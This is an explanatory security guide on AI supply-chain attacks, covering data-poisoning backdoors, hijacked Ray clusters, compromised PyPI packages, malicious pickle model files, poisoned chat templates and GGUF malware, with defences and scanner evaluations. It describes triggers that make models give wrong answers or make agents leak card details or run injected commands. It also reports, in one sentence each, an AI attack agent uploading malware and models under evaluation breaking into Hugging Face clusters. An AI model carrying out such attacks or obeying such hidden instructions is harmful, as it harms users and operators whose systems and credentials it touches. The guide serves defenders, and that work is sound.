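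**Duplicate and outlier filters.** A duplicate filter would catch a fraudster who pasted the same ticket 300 times, if it also looks for near-copies. It misses text that a language model has reworded, and it may also miss copied comments. Deduplication made no difference in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, probably because the filter compared whole pages and each comment was on a different page.

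Outlier filters remove examples that look statistically odd. They should work well against random gibberish but badly against the plain prose that was Hu and colleagues' most effective poison. Clean-label examples are meant to look normal. If the bank tightens the filter to catch them, it will start to discard real but unusual tickets, such as those from customers who write in a second language.

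Adding more filters may not solve this, because defences can interfere with one another. For *Landseer* (2026), Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues surveyed 35 published defences against poisoning and other risks, got 11 of them working in a shared pipeline and tried about 700 combinations. The results depended partly on the order of the defences, so the bank would have to test its own combination.

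**Held-out trigger tests.** Testers can keep a set of inputs out of training, then compare the model's answers to them with and without a suspected trigger added. Good candidates are strings that recur suspiciously often in the training data, such as a phone number that appears in 300 tickets about lost cards. The test misses any trigger that nobody thinks to try, and it may also miss one if the guess is close but not exact. When Souly and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models strings that resembled the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally.

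Testers also need to repeat each attempt many times. With the rare string, the largest agent that Hu and colleagues trained showed no sign of the poisoning in 32 tries on almost 90% of prompts. The test data needs protection too. ASD's ACSC warns that a comparison is worthless if the reference data is also poisoned.

**Retraining from a clean snapshot.** Once the bank finds the fraudster's tickets, it can fine-tune again on a version of the dataset from before the first one arrived. This works only if somebody can date the first bad ticket, and it leaves in any poison older than the snapshot. The bank would also have to discard the conversations it saved while the poisoned assistant was running, because some contain the fraudster's phone number and would otherwise go into the next round of training.

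If the backdoor came with the downloaded base model, retraining on clean tickets does not help, and the bank would need a different base model. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the agents still had their backdoors after three rounds of clean training. The NSA advises asking a model's developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, but this does not cover poison the developer has not found.

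## How are training clusters and software dependencies hijacked?

Clean data won't help the bank if an intruder controls the machines that train its model. Those machines are valuable even to an intruder with no interest in the model. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) puts the price of renting one Nvidia A100, a processor made for training, at $3–4 an hour. An intruder can use it to mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense.

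Training machines also have access to many other systems. A fine-tuning job has to read the support tickets, fetch code and write to the registry, often overnight and unattended, so staff give it long-lived credentials. *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins's account of attacks that IBM's security testers carried out for clients, reports that these credentials are frequently stored in environment variables, settings that any program in the job can read. Much of the software, including the distributed-training features of PyTorch and TensorFlow, is also designed for a trusted network.

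### ShadowRay: a cluster that took jobs from anyone

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a computation over a cluster of machines. A user sends a job to one machine, the head node, which distributes the work to the rest. A job can contain any command, because Ray is designed to run its users' code. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) that until November 2025 Ray had no built-in way to check who was sending a job. Without such a check, anyone who could reach the head node over the network could run code on the whole cluster. Bishop Fox, a security firm, warned that on a typical Amazon installation an intruder could also try to obtain the cluster's cloud credentials.

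Attackers were using the weakness, now catalogued as CVE-2023-48022, before it had a catalogue number. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors hit. Oligo Security, the vendor that discovered and named the campaign, found that intruders had controlled some machines for at least seven months. Many machines still held a history of typed commands, which showed the intruders what was on those machines. According to Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024), the break-ins exposed database passwords, keys to other machines and tokens for services such as Slack and Hugging Face.

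In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo described a second campaign by different attackers. The attackers first sent a harmless-looking job to Ray addresses across the internet, telling each machine that received it to contact a server they were watching. Any machine that did so was open to attack. They then sent larger jobs and used Ray's scheduler to place their software on every machine in the cluster. When something failed, they read the error messages in Ray's job log and fixed the problem.

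The mining software used only about 60% of the processors to avoid notice, and ran under names that resembled those of ordinary system processes. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while the miner was using them. A scheduled task fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from GitLab, a code-hosting site. The attackers also shut down rival miners, flooded another server with traffic and used captured clusters to search for new ones. GitLab removed their account on 5 November. They moved to GitHub, which blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account within two hours.

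Lumelsky and Elbaz report that, besides mining cryptocurrency, the attackers copied database credentials with full administrative rights. They could also reach a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets on one victim's network drive. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

### How many victims?

The number people quote from this campaign, 230,000, is Lumelsky and Elbaz's count of Ray servers exposed to the internet, not of victims. They used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and they say that some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. They confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or already compromised, and don't say how many.

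Even the growth in exposure is uncertain. The post compares 230,000 servers with "the few thousand" of early 2024, but a picture caption calls the increase tenfold, which would mean there were more than 20,000 to begin with. Oligo also sells protection against this kind of attack. Still, the post's job logs and screenshots from captured clusters establish that the attacks were real and that some victims were large. Toyama (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege*, adds that several established botnets (networks of hijacked machines) now exploit the same weakness, though this too comes from a vendor's own monitoring.

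### Flaw or design decision?

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) called the five problems that researchers had reported "bugs rather than vulnerabilities" and said the company had fixed four of them. The fifth was the open job interface. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray's documentation tells users to run it only in a strictly controlled network. The database marks the entry "Disputed".

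Anyscale's position was reasonable, since Ray is built to run code, but security teams had no fixed version to install. They usually learn about a vulnerability from a scanner and close it by updating the software. Lumelsky and Elbaz found attackers using the weakness on fully updated copies of Ray. A warning in the documentation helps only the people who read it, and the person who starts a cluster in a hurry is often a data scientist who doesn't manage the firewall.

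Anyscale has since moved towards its critics' position without conceding the argument. Ray 2.52, released in November 2025, introduced a token, a shared secret that every machine and user must present when the feature is on. Saglam wrote that it would ship "as an opt-out", but in that version it was off by default. The security firm VulnCheck issued a second catalogue number for that default, then withdrew it because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. In a later post about a different Ray flaw that attackers had exploited, Anyscale described the token as an opt-in.

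The defaults now depend on the version and on how someone starts the cluster. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication when a script starts a cluster on its own machine. If an operator starts a head node by hand without creating a token, the cluster runs without authentication and only logs a warning. From version 2.61, according to that release's documentation, every cluster requires a token unless the operator disables that requirement, and the same manual start fails until a token exists. The bank should therefore check each cluster rather than assume that a recent version is safe.

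Network isolation would have stopped this attack at the first step, because the attackers' test job would never have reached the head node. Authenticated job submission would have stopped it one step later, and it still works if someone misconfigures the firewall. But all users share the same authentication token, which never expires and crosses the network in plain text unless the operator adds encryption.

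Strict limits on outbound traffic would also have helped, because a cluster that can't contact unknown servers can't respond to the test job or reach a mining pool. But the attackers hosted their software on GitLab and GitHub, which many training jobs need, and sent their mining traffic through the port normally used for encrypted web traffic. A rule that only restricted ports would have allowed both the downloads and the mining traffic.

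### LiteLLM: stolen through a security scanner

A cluster with no open ports can still be hijacked through the software it installs. Suppose the bank's fine-tuning job has an outside model grade the assistant's answers, and it calls that model through LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs one interface to many language-model services. The job's setup file lists LiteLLM without specifying a version, so each time the job starts, the installer downloads the newest release from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The new code then runs with all the job's permissions. The bank may not know that it uses LiteLLM, because another package can install it as a dependency.

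On 24 March 2026, the newest release of LiteLLM on PyPI was malicious. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that developers use to scan their software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy without pinning its version. LiteLLM's founders believe the compromised scanner could read the permanent credentials for publishing releases, because all the steps of the build shared the environment that held them (Dholakia and Jaff, *Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). In their account, the attackers then uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 straight to PyPI, without touching LiteLLM's source code.

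The malicious code searched for environment variables, SSH keys (which log in to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages clusters. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that looked like LiteLLM's but wasn't, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In version 1.82.7, the code ran only when a program loaded the infected part of the package. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs automatically, so installing the package was enough, as *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) pointed out.

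LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure deserves more trust because PyPI ran the servers and carried out the quarantine. On its timeline, the 40 minutes would also have ended before the first user report, which came 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload. Counted from 10:39, PyPI's figure puts the quarantine at about 13:11. A community script that LiteLLM published for finding affected build jobs only checks up to 12:44 by default, so it could miss later installs. LiteLLM's own advice to check everything installed up to 16:00 is safer because it covers the whole period on either estimate.

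Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. An automated job may download the same package many times a day, so this isn't the number of victims, but it does give a rough idea of what share of installations take the newest version. PyPI normally sees about 1,700 LiteLLM installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes, and 119,000 is 46% of that. PyPI estimates the share at 40–50%.

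LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, was safe because its developers had pinned their dependencies, naming an exact version of each. Pinning would have protected the bank too. Even after a bad install, limiting outbound traffic to known addresses would have protected it. A list of known bad addresses would have missed one that the attackers had just set up.

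LiteLLM could have prevented the compromise by either pinning Trivy or keeping the publishing credentials away from the scanner. Dholakia and Jaff have since begun to run tests, scans and publishing in separate environments. They are also moving to PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which gives the release system a credential that expires soon after it is issued. Short-lived credentials alone might not have prevented the compromise, because a malicious scanner running inside the publishing step could use one before it expired. This is why the separate environments are needed, and why PyPI also advises having a person approve each release.

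### PyTorch Lightning: a release nobody had reason to doubt

Five weeks later attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a package used much more directly in training. It organises PyTorch training code, so it runs on the machines that hold the data and the processors. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) dates the malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, to 30 April 2026. Their code gathered developers' credentials and could publish further infected packages.

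PyTorch Lightning's maintainers have disclosed less than LiteLLM's. Their advisory, *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (GitHub, 2026), confirms that the two versions were compromised and describes code "consistent with a credential harvesting mechanism". It doesn't state how long the packages were live, how many people installed them or what the attackers obtained. On 12 May the maintainers were still investigating the cause. They told users to replace every API key, access token, SSH key and service credential on affected systems, rebuild those systems from a clean state and return to version 2.6.1.

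Snyk, a security vendor, plausibly suggests that someone with a permanent PyPI token uploaded the files for version 2.6.3 directly, because the project's public code repository had no tag for that version and no record of the automated release process running for it. Version 2.6.2 looked more legitimate. The developers had announced it weeks earlier but it had never reached PyPI, and at least one user had complained that it was missing, so when it appeared it looked like a late release.

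If Snyk is right, short-lived publishing credentials would have interrupted the attack, because there would have been no permanent token to steal. Pinning would have helped teams whose lock file already named 2.6.1, because they would have kept getting that version. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook argues that hashes alone would not have helped, since the malicious files were genuine uploads to PyPI. That is true for anyone who created or updated a lock file that day, because the tool would have recorded the malicious file's hash as the correct one.

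Pinning therefore protects a team only until it updates. For updates, PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days. The LiteLLM packages were available for less than three hours, well within that window. Cooldowns also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises teams to scan for known vulnerabilities and let those fixes through early. The common shortcut of running `pip freeze` gives less protection than it seems to, because it lists versions without hashes and so doesn't produce a lock file in this sense.

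### What a stolen login allows

Credentials taken in attacks like these also work on commercial training platforms, where the intruder needs no malicious package or open port. IBM's earlier work covered theft from Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. Hawkins extends that work to Amazon's SageMaker and to MLflow, an open-source tool that records training runs and stores models, and shows how an intruder can use one login to get the next.

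In one scenario, the testers start with a phishing email and eventually reach a data scientist's computer, where they find a login for Azure Machine Learning. The login gives them access to a notebook, an interactive document in which data scientists write and run code. The notebook contains the MLflow password in plain text, which they use to download the company's models. Hawkins's team has carried out such attacks on clients who agreed to them, so the techniques work in real companies. Hawkins gives no figures on how often criminals use them.

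The permissions required are surprisingly modest. The controls in the last column are among those that Hawkins recommends.

| What the intruder does | Access needed | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a model from SageMaker | Read-only access to SageMaker and its file storage | A stolen model, with any passwords left inside it | Accept storage requests only from known network addresses |
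| Replaces a stored model file | Read-only access to SageMaker, write access to the storage | Control of the machine that later loads the model | Restrict who can write to the storage, and verify files before use |
| Adds a start-up script to a notebook machine | Full access to SageMaker | Complete control of that machine | Keep administrative rights in a separate account |
| Changes the training code | A token for the code repository | Commands that run when the next job fetches the code | Give tokens an expiry date |

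Many teams would miss the attack in the second row. The intruder needs no permission to change anything in SageMaker itself, because the registry only points to files in ordinary cloud storage. A bank that guards its registry carefully but lets every data scientist write to that storage is still exposed.

A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, stops an intruder who has only a password. It does less against the phishing method in Hawkins's Azure scenario, in which the data scientist approves a login that the attacker started, giving the attacker an access token without the need for a password. A second factor also doesn't help with keys that programs use. IBM notes that BigML's keys have no expiry date, so a key that a developer leaked two years ago may still work.

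Separate accounts for training and release limit the damage when a credential leaks. The bank's fine-tuning job needs to read the tickets and save a candidate model in one folder. It doesn't need access to the approved version, which a different account can copy to the servers after testing. Someone who steals the training job's credential could then read the tickets and corrupt the next candidate, but could not replace the assistant that customers are using.

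## How can a model file carry an attack, and what do scanners catch?

An attacker who publishes a tampered model on a public hub needs no stolen login, because the bank's own data scientists download the file and load it with their own permissions. The attack can sit in four parts of the model artefact: instructions that run while a file loads, code or settings beside the weights, the chat template, and spare bytes at the end of a file. (A backdoor that a model learned from poisoned data sits in the weights themselves, where file scanners can't see it.)

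### Code that runs while a file loads

Loading a model involves deserialisation, which means rebuilding program objects from a stored file. Python's standard format for this is pickle. PyTorch's traditional model files contain a pickle file, which is a list of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. One instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, *ShadowPickle*, 2026).

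In a legitimate file, those functions build the tables that hold the weights. But the format accepts almost any function on the machine. If a file names Python's `print` function and supplies the word "hello", the word appears on the data scientist's screen before anyone has asked the model a question. An attacker would instead name a function that runs system commands.

In March 2026, somebody uploaded a model to Hugging Face, the largest model hub, that gave the attacker a remote command line on any computer that loaded it (Ali and Case, 2026, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*). The hub's scanners missed it for three days, during which it was downloaded 108 times. The uploader had used an old PyTorch packaging format, and *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) had already described this way of getting past scanners. Comparing file sizes would have raised suspicion, because the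 repository claimed to hold a language model that needs about 300 MB of weights, but the weights file was only 10.2 kB.

### Code and settings beside the weights

Some models need Python code that the standard libraries don't include, so their developers put it in the model's repository and give its location in a settings file that the loading library reads. Hugging Face's transformers library, which most people use to load language models, runs such code only if the user changes the option `trust_remote_code` from its default of false to true.

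On 24 November 2026, an AI attack agent running on GPT-5.4 uploaded a fake Llama model, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security firm JFrog. The model's settings file pointed to code that stole credentials. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was written to break out of the library that renders it. PyTorch's current defaults would have blocked the pickle files, and transformers would have blocked the template.

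Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's own test run triggered the stealer and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a model that contained only settings and code, with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The code sent what it stole to a Hugging Face repository, so ThreatRoundup recommends allowing servers that load models to download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

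Leaving `trust_remote_code` off protects the bank only if the library enforces the setting, and in 2026 researchers published several cases in which it didn't. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, a flaw that let one field in a model's settings file make transformers download and run code from another repository without warning the user.

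Pluto says the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that had the optional kernels package. The public catalogue GCVE (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's range is more convincing because Pluto identifies the release that introduced the vulnerable code, but upgrading to 5.3.0 is right in either case.

Pluto's count of about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the 27 weeks before the fix greatly overstates the exposure, because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. The slow spread of the fix is more worrying. Hugging Face released it on 4 March, but the catalogue entry didn't appear until 24 May, so vulnerability scanners had no entry to match for more than 11 weeks. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs.

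INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a related flaw in the code that loads LightGlue models. The library read `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded settings file and let that value override the user's choice, so a stranger's file could enable remote code even if the user had disallowed it.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library checked for custom code in one step and loaded the model in a later one, so any code that appeared only in the later step ran unchecked. In one variant, the loader ran a file with a particular name that the check ignored. In another, the attacker changed the repository between the two steps, a gap of about 0.3 seconds. An attacker would struggle to target a specific person this way, but the owner of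 a popular repository could swap the code in and out repeatedly and catch a few of the many people downloading it.

Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed these flaws. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the release to 1 May, while Zaban and Shani date it to 30 April. For the 0.3-second race, GCVE (2026) records a proof of concept but no attacks on real users. If the bank pins its download to one exact revision of a repository, both steps use the same files and the race disappears. Pinning does not protect against malicious code already in that revision.

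Zaban and Shani report that in July 2026 code from a malicious dataset repository ran on one of Hugging Face's own processing machines, and that the intruder then collected credentials and entered several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it was evaluating with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models.

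### Instructions in the chat template

The chat template, which formats a conversation for the model, is a small program, usually written in the Jinja language. It runs before every reply and can contain conditions. For example, a harmless template could check whether the customer has written "good morning" and, if so, add an instruction to end the reply with a joke about the weather. The customer would see the joke but not the instruction, and the model's weights would be unchanged.

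In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned chat templates on 18 open-weight models from seven families. They asked the models factual questions using either a clean or a poisoned template, with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". When the phrase was present, the poisoned template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

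Average accuracy fell from about 90% to 15% when both the poisoned template and the trigger phrase were present. With only one of them, it changed by less than two percentage points on average. The drop shows how well the models follow instructions, including hidden ones. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model normally said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a priest, but with the trigger it said a doctor.

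A second template told models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. They included it in about 90% of replies when told to make it visible, 81% when told to hide it in a comment and 67% when told to encode it. No model included it without the trigger.

The researchers also compared four inference engines, the programs that run a model: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The attack's success differed by less than 5% on average. The comparison covered only three models, all with 7 or 8 billion weights, but the result is unsurprising because each engine renders the same template before the model runs.

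The consequences are worse when a model can take actions. In all four trials with the trigger, a shopping agent sent test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. On a standard set of agent tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded 61% and 69% of the time with two models, and 19% with a third, Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute the low figure to Qwen running out of tokens while reasoning, rather than to caution.

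Filters that inspect customers' messages don't help, because the instruction isn't in the message. One defence cut the attack's success on a second set of tasks from 83% to 36%, but with that defence in place the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks. *BadTemplate* (2026) reports testing a similar attack on six open-source and three closed models.

### Bytes at the end of a file, and a trigger that came later

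The GGUF format packs a model's weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file, and people often use it to run models on ordinary computers. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Volunteers convert many of them from the original developers' releases, so a copy from an unknown account looks normal.

A GGUF file's header specifies where the weights begin and end, and the loading program ignores everything after that. An attacker can therefore append a program to the file without changing how the model works. The appended program won't run by itself, so the attacker also needs a way to extract and start it.

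On 26 November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The five models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Düzgün (2026) published the results on the security site Malspark in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

Three came from the account timdedid. When a user's message contained a very common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The other two, from the account Mir2k, combined a poisoned template with an appended Windows program. The program was a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control a computer from a distance. It also stole passwords and mined cryptocurrency.

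ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the timeline. Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of which were empty placeholders named after models people were expecting. The two real uploads already contained the hidden program, but their templates were clean. On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates, and from then on each model began every answer with a command. If a user pasted it into PowerShell, a Windows command tool, the command would extract the program from the model file and start it.

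The delay probably helped the attacker avoid notice. The most visible part of the attack is a command at the top of every answer, and it was absent for the first four days. Anyone who tried the model or read its template during that time would have found nothing wrong, while the repositories built up downloads and a clean record. The attacker may also not have finished the attack yet, since Mir2k changed the templates twice on the same day and the earlier version looked for the model file in only one folder. A team that approved the model on 23 November and let its servers fetch updates would have received the malicious version without another review.

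### Why downloads are not victims

Düzgün's headline refers to "2400+ victims", but Düzgün explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. As with the LiteLLM packages, repeated downloads can inflate the count. Mir2k's models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and copies downloaded before 26 November had the hidden program but not the template that leads users to start it. Even the later version worked only if a user ran the model on Windows and pasted a strange command. The timdedid template could do harm only if an agent had permission to run commands.

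Düzgün concludes that at most 2,428 users were affected. That is probably true but not certain, because a company may copy one download to 20 laptops. ThreatRoundup also mentions a copy of a timdedid model on another service, Ollama, whose downloads Hugging Face would not count.

The bank's staff should not take a high download count as a sign that a model is safe, because attackers may inflate the count themselves. In May 2026, a repository that imitated OpenAI reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Pluto. The news site Claw Times reports that HiddenLayer suspected the download count was artificial and that most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository looked auto-generated. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository Open OSS Privacy Filter* describes how the malware took screenshots and copied the keys to cryptocurrency wallets after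 the victim ran a script by hand.

### What scanners catch

Most model scanners are static, meaning they read a file without running it. PickleScan and ModelScan, for example, compare the functions named in a pickle file with a list of dangerous ones. Some tools use a list of permitted functions instead. Hugging Face runs PickleScan, scanners from JFrog and Protect AI, and general antivirus tools.

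Ali and Case compared several scanners with their own tool, ModelShield, which loads each model and monitors what it does. Their main test set came from the developers of PickleBall, a restricted loader, and has 84 malicious and 252 clean models. They also tried 29 published ways of evading scanners and checked 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found on Hugging Face in spring 2026.

| Tool | Missed, of 84 malicious | False alarms, of 252 clean | Caught, of 29 evasions | Caught, of 41 from the hub |
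|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) | 9 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 5 (6.0%) | 16 (6.3%) | 14 | 23 |
| ModelAudit | 2 (2.4%) | 91 (36.1%) | 19 | 38 |
| Fickling | 82 (97.6%) | 252 (100%) | 18 | 33 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) | – | – |
| ModelShield | 37 (44.0%) | 0 | 29 | 41 |

The last column is biased toward ModelShield, which necessarily scores 41 out of 41 because it was used to find those models. PickleBall has a similar advantage on its own developers' test set. Fickling did badly on the main set because it couldn't read PyTorch's archive format, but it detected every plain pickle file among the 41.

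PickleScan missed 6% of the malicious models in the main test but 44% of those from the hub. Its list of dangerous functions lacked many that the hub attackers used, including some from Python's ordinary email and file-transfer modules. Developers can add the missing functions, but *The Art of Hide and Seek* calls such lists inherently incomplete. The evasions in the fourth column mostly replace a listed function with an unlisted one that does the same job, or wrap the file in a type of archive the scanner can't open.

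ModelShield's 37 misses are of a different kind. Of the files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything Ali and Case considered harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. Another five needed packages that weren't installed, and four targeted Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux. Ali and Case stress that the tool flagged every harmful pattern it observed. This is only partly reassuring for the bank, because a file that prints a message during loading has still run a stranger's code, and a real attacker could make the code wait for a particular date or machine.

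These results provide little evidence about attacks that use templates or appended bytes. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, the site's scanners did not flag them. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners also did not flag Mir2k's files. Düzgün published a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks for both kinds of attack, but its detection and false-alarm rates still need independent testing.

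### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a scanner checks all 3,273,389 repositories, counting each as one file, and five are malicious. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean files, it raises about 3,273 false alarms. Even if it catches all five malicious files, about one alarm in 656 is real.

In general, if *p* is the share of files that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* the share of clean files that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

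*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on how *p* compares with *f*. In this example *p* is about 0.00015%, so for half the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 650,000 clean files. At the 6.3% false-positive rate that Ali and Case measured for ModelScan and PickleScan, there would be about 208,000 false alarms. ModelShield wrongly flagged none of 252 files, which is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, or roughly 39,000 false alarms.

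Ali and Case saw the same effect on real uploads. They ran all the static scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face, and together the tools flagged 565. They inspected these by hand and confirmed eight as malicious, about one in 70. ModelShield caught five of the eight.

Eight in 10,000 is also far more than five in 3.27 million. Düzgün's count covers only models that were still online and hid their attacks in GGUF files, so it leaves out malicious pickle files and anything the hub had already removed. Ali and Case's 41 models, from a scan of 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face, include demonstrations as well as crimes. They call only two of them real-world malware. Nobody has a good estimate of the true share, but false alarms would outnumber real ones at any of these rates.

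False alarms are a much smaller problem for the bank than for the hub. If the bank downloads 200 models a year, a 6.3% rate means about 13 false alarms, and someone can investigate each one. The bank can therefore use a stricter scanner than Hugging Face can, or reject every file that references an unexpected function.

### Choosing defences

Each defence in the table covers some of the four routes.

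| Defence | Pickle code | Code or settings beside the weights | Poisoned template | Appended bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Prevents it | No effect | No effect | Rejects the file |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Blocks most known attacks | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| `trust_remote_code` off, libraries updated | No effect | Blocks it, apart from undiscovered flaws | No effect | No effect |
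| Static scanner | Catches many, with known gaps | Depends on the tool | Usually misses it | Usually misses them |
| Template comparison | No effect | No effect | Reveals changes | No effect |
| Isolated machine | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits what an agent can reach during tests | Limits the damage if someone starts the program |

**Safetensors** stores numbers and a description of their layout, with no instructions to run. Düzgün notes that its loader also rejects a file that the weights don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't append a program. Using this format is the bank's best single choice because it removes a risk that scanners can only reduce. But it covers only the weights file. The settings, custom code and template are in other files, so the transformers flaw could have affected a model with safe weights.

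**Restricted loaders**, the default in PyTorch 2.6 and later, allow a pickle file to call only approved functions. Pradhan and colleagues got past this restriction by replacing code that the loader allows by name. They report that this variant had a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners, and they propose fixes. The default is still worth keeping because it would have blocked the AI agent's pickle files, but it doesn't make pickle files from strangers safe to load. Strict lists can also block safe models, as PickleBall did when it blocked every malicious model in the test and a fifth of the clean ones.

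**Template inspection** takes little effort because templates are short, readable text. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template from a GGUF file and comparing it line by line with the original developer's version. A poisoned template in their tests had fewer than ten extra lines, which are easy to miss in a template of several hundred lines but obvious in a comparison. But many organisations change their templates for good reasons, so a hub that flagged every difference would again raise too many false alarms.

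Fogel and colleagues suggest that hubs look instead for templates that search the user's message for a particular phrase and then insert an instruction, though they admit that an attacker could disguise this. *BadTemplate* proposes having a language model judge each template. The 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so a hub could review each of those once and then check only new ones. When Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models, neither committed to a fix.

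**Loading on an isolated machine** means opening the model for the first time on a computer with no credentials, no customer data and no route to the internal network. It works even if nobody recognises the attack. Detecting attacks there also requires a tool that records what the model does. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 for ModelScan and under 0.1 for PickleScan. One copy can check about 4,900 models a day, far more than the bank needs, but would take nearly two years to check every model on Hugging Face.

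Testing a model in isolation won't reveal a poisoned template if nobody types its trigger, and the template then goes into production with the approved model. The bank can avoid this by supplying its own template. ThreatRoundup points out that llama.cpp can load a reviewed template from a separate file and ignore the one in the download. The bank's developers would then have to update that file whenever they change models.

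## How can a team verify where a model came from?

A scanner looks for signs of an attack inside a file. The bank can also check whether the file is the one its developer released, without understanding the contents. This check requires provenance, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and how it was made.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and the same file always gives the same hash. For a file containing only the five letters "hello", the hash begins with 2cf24dba. Capitalising the "h" changes one byte, and the hash then begins with 185f8db3. The remaining characters differ just as much. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash, so the bank can check a 100-gigabyte model by comparing 64 characters.

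This comparison is useless if the hash comes from the same place as the file, since an attacker who can replace one can replace the other. A hash that the bank recorded earlier is safer, but Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that it can't show that the file was right in the first place.

A digital signature links the file to a publisher. The publisher generates two mathematically related keys, keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. A signing program uses the private key and the file's hash to compute the signature, a short string that anyone can check with the public key. Without the private key, an attacker can't produce a signature that passes the check, and a signature copied from one file fails on any other.

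The bank still has to get the right public key. In NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download the company's certificate, a file that holds its public key, from the same web address as its model catalogue, NGC. Someone who took over the catalogue could therefore supply a false certificate along with false models. The bank should keep the first certificate it downloads and investigate if it later changes.

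### Signing a folder of files

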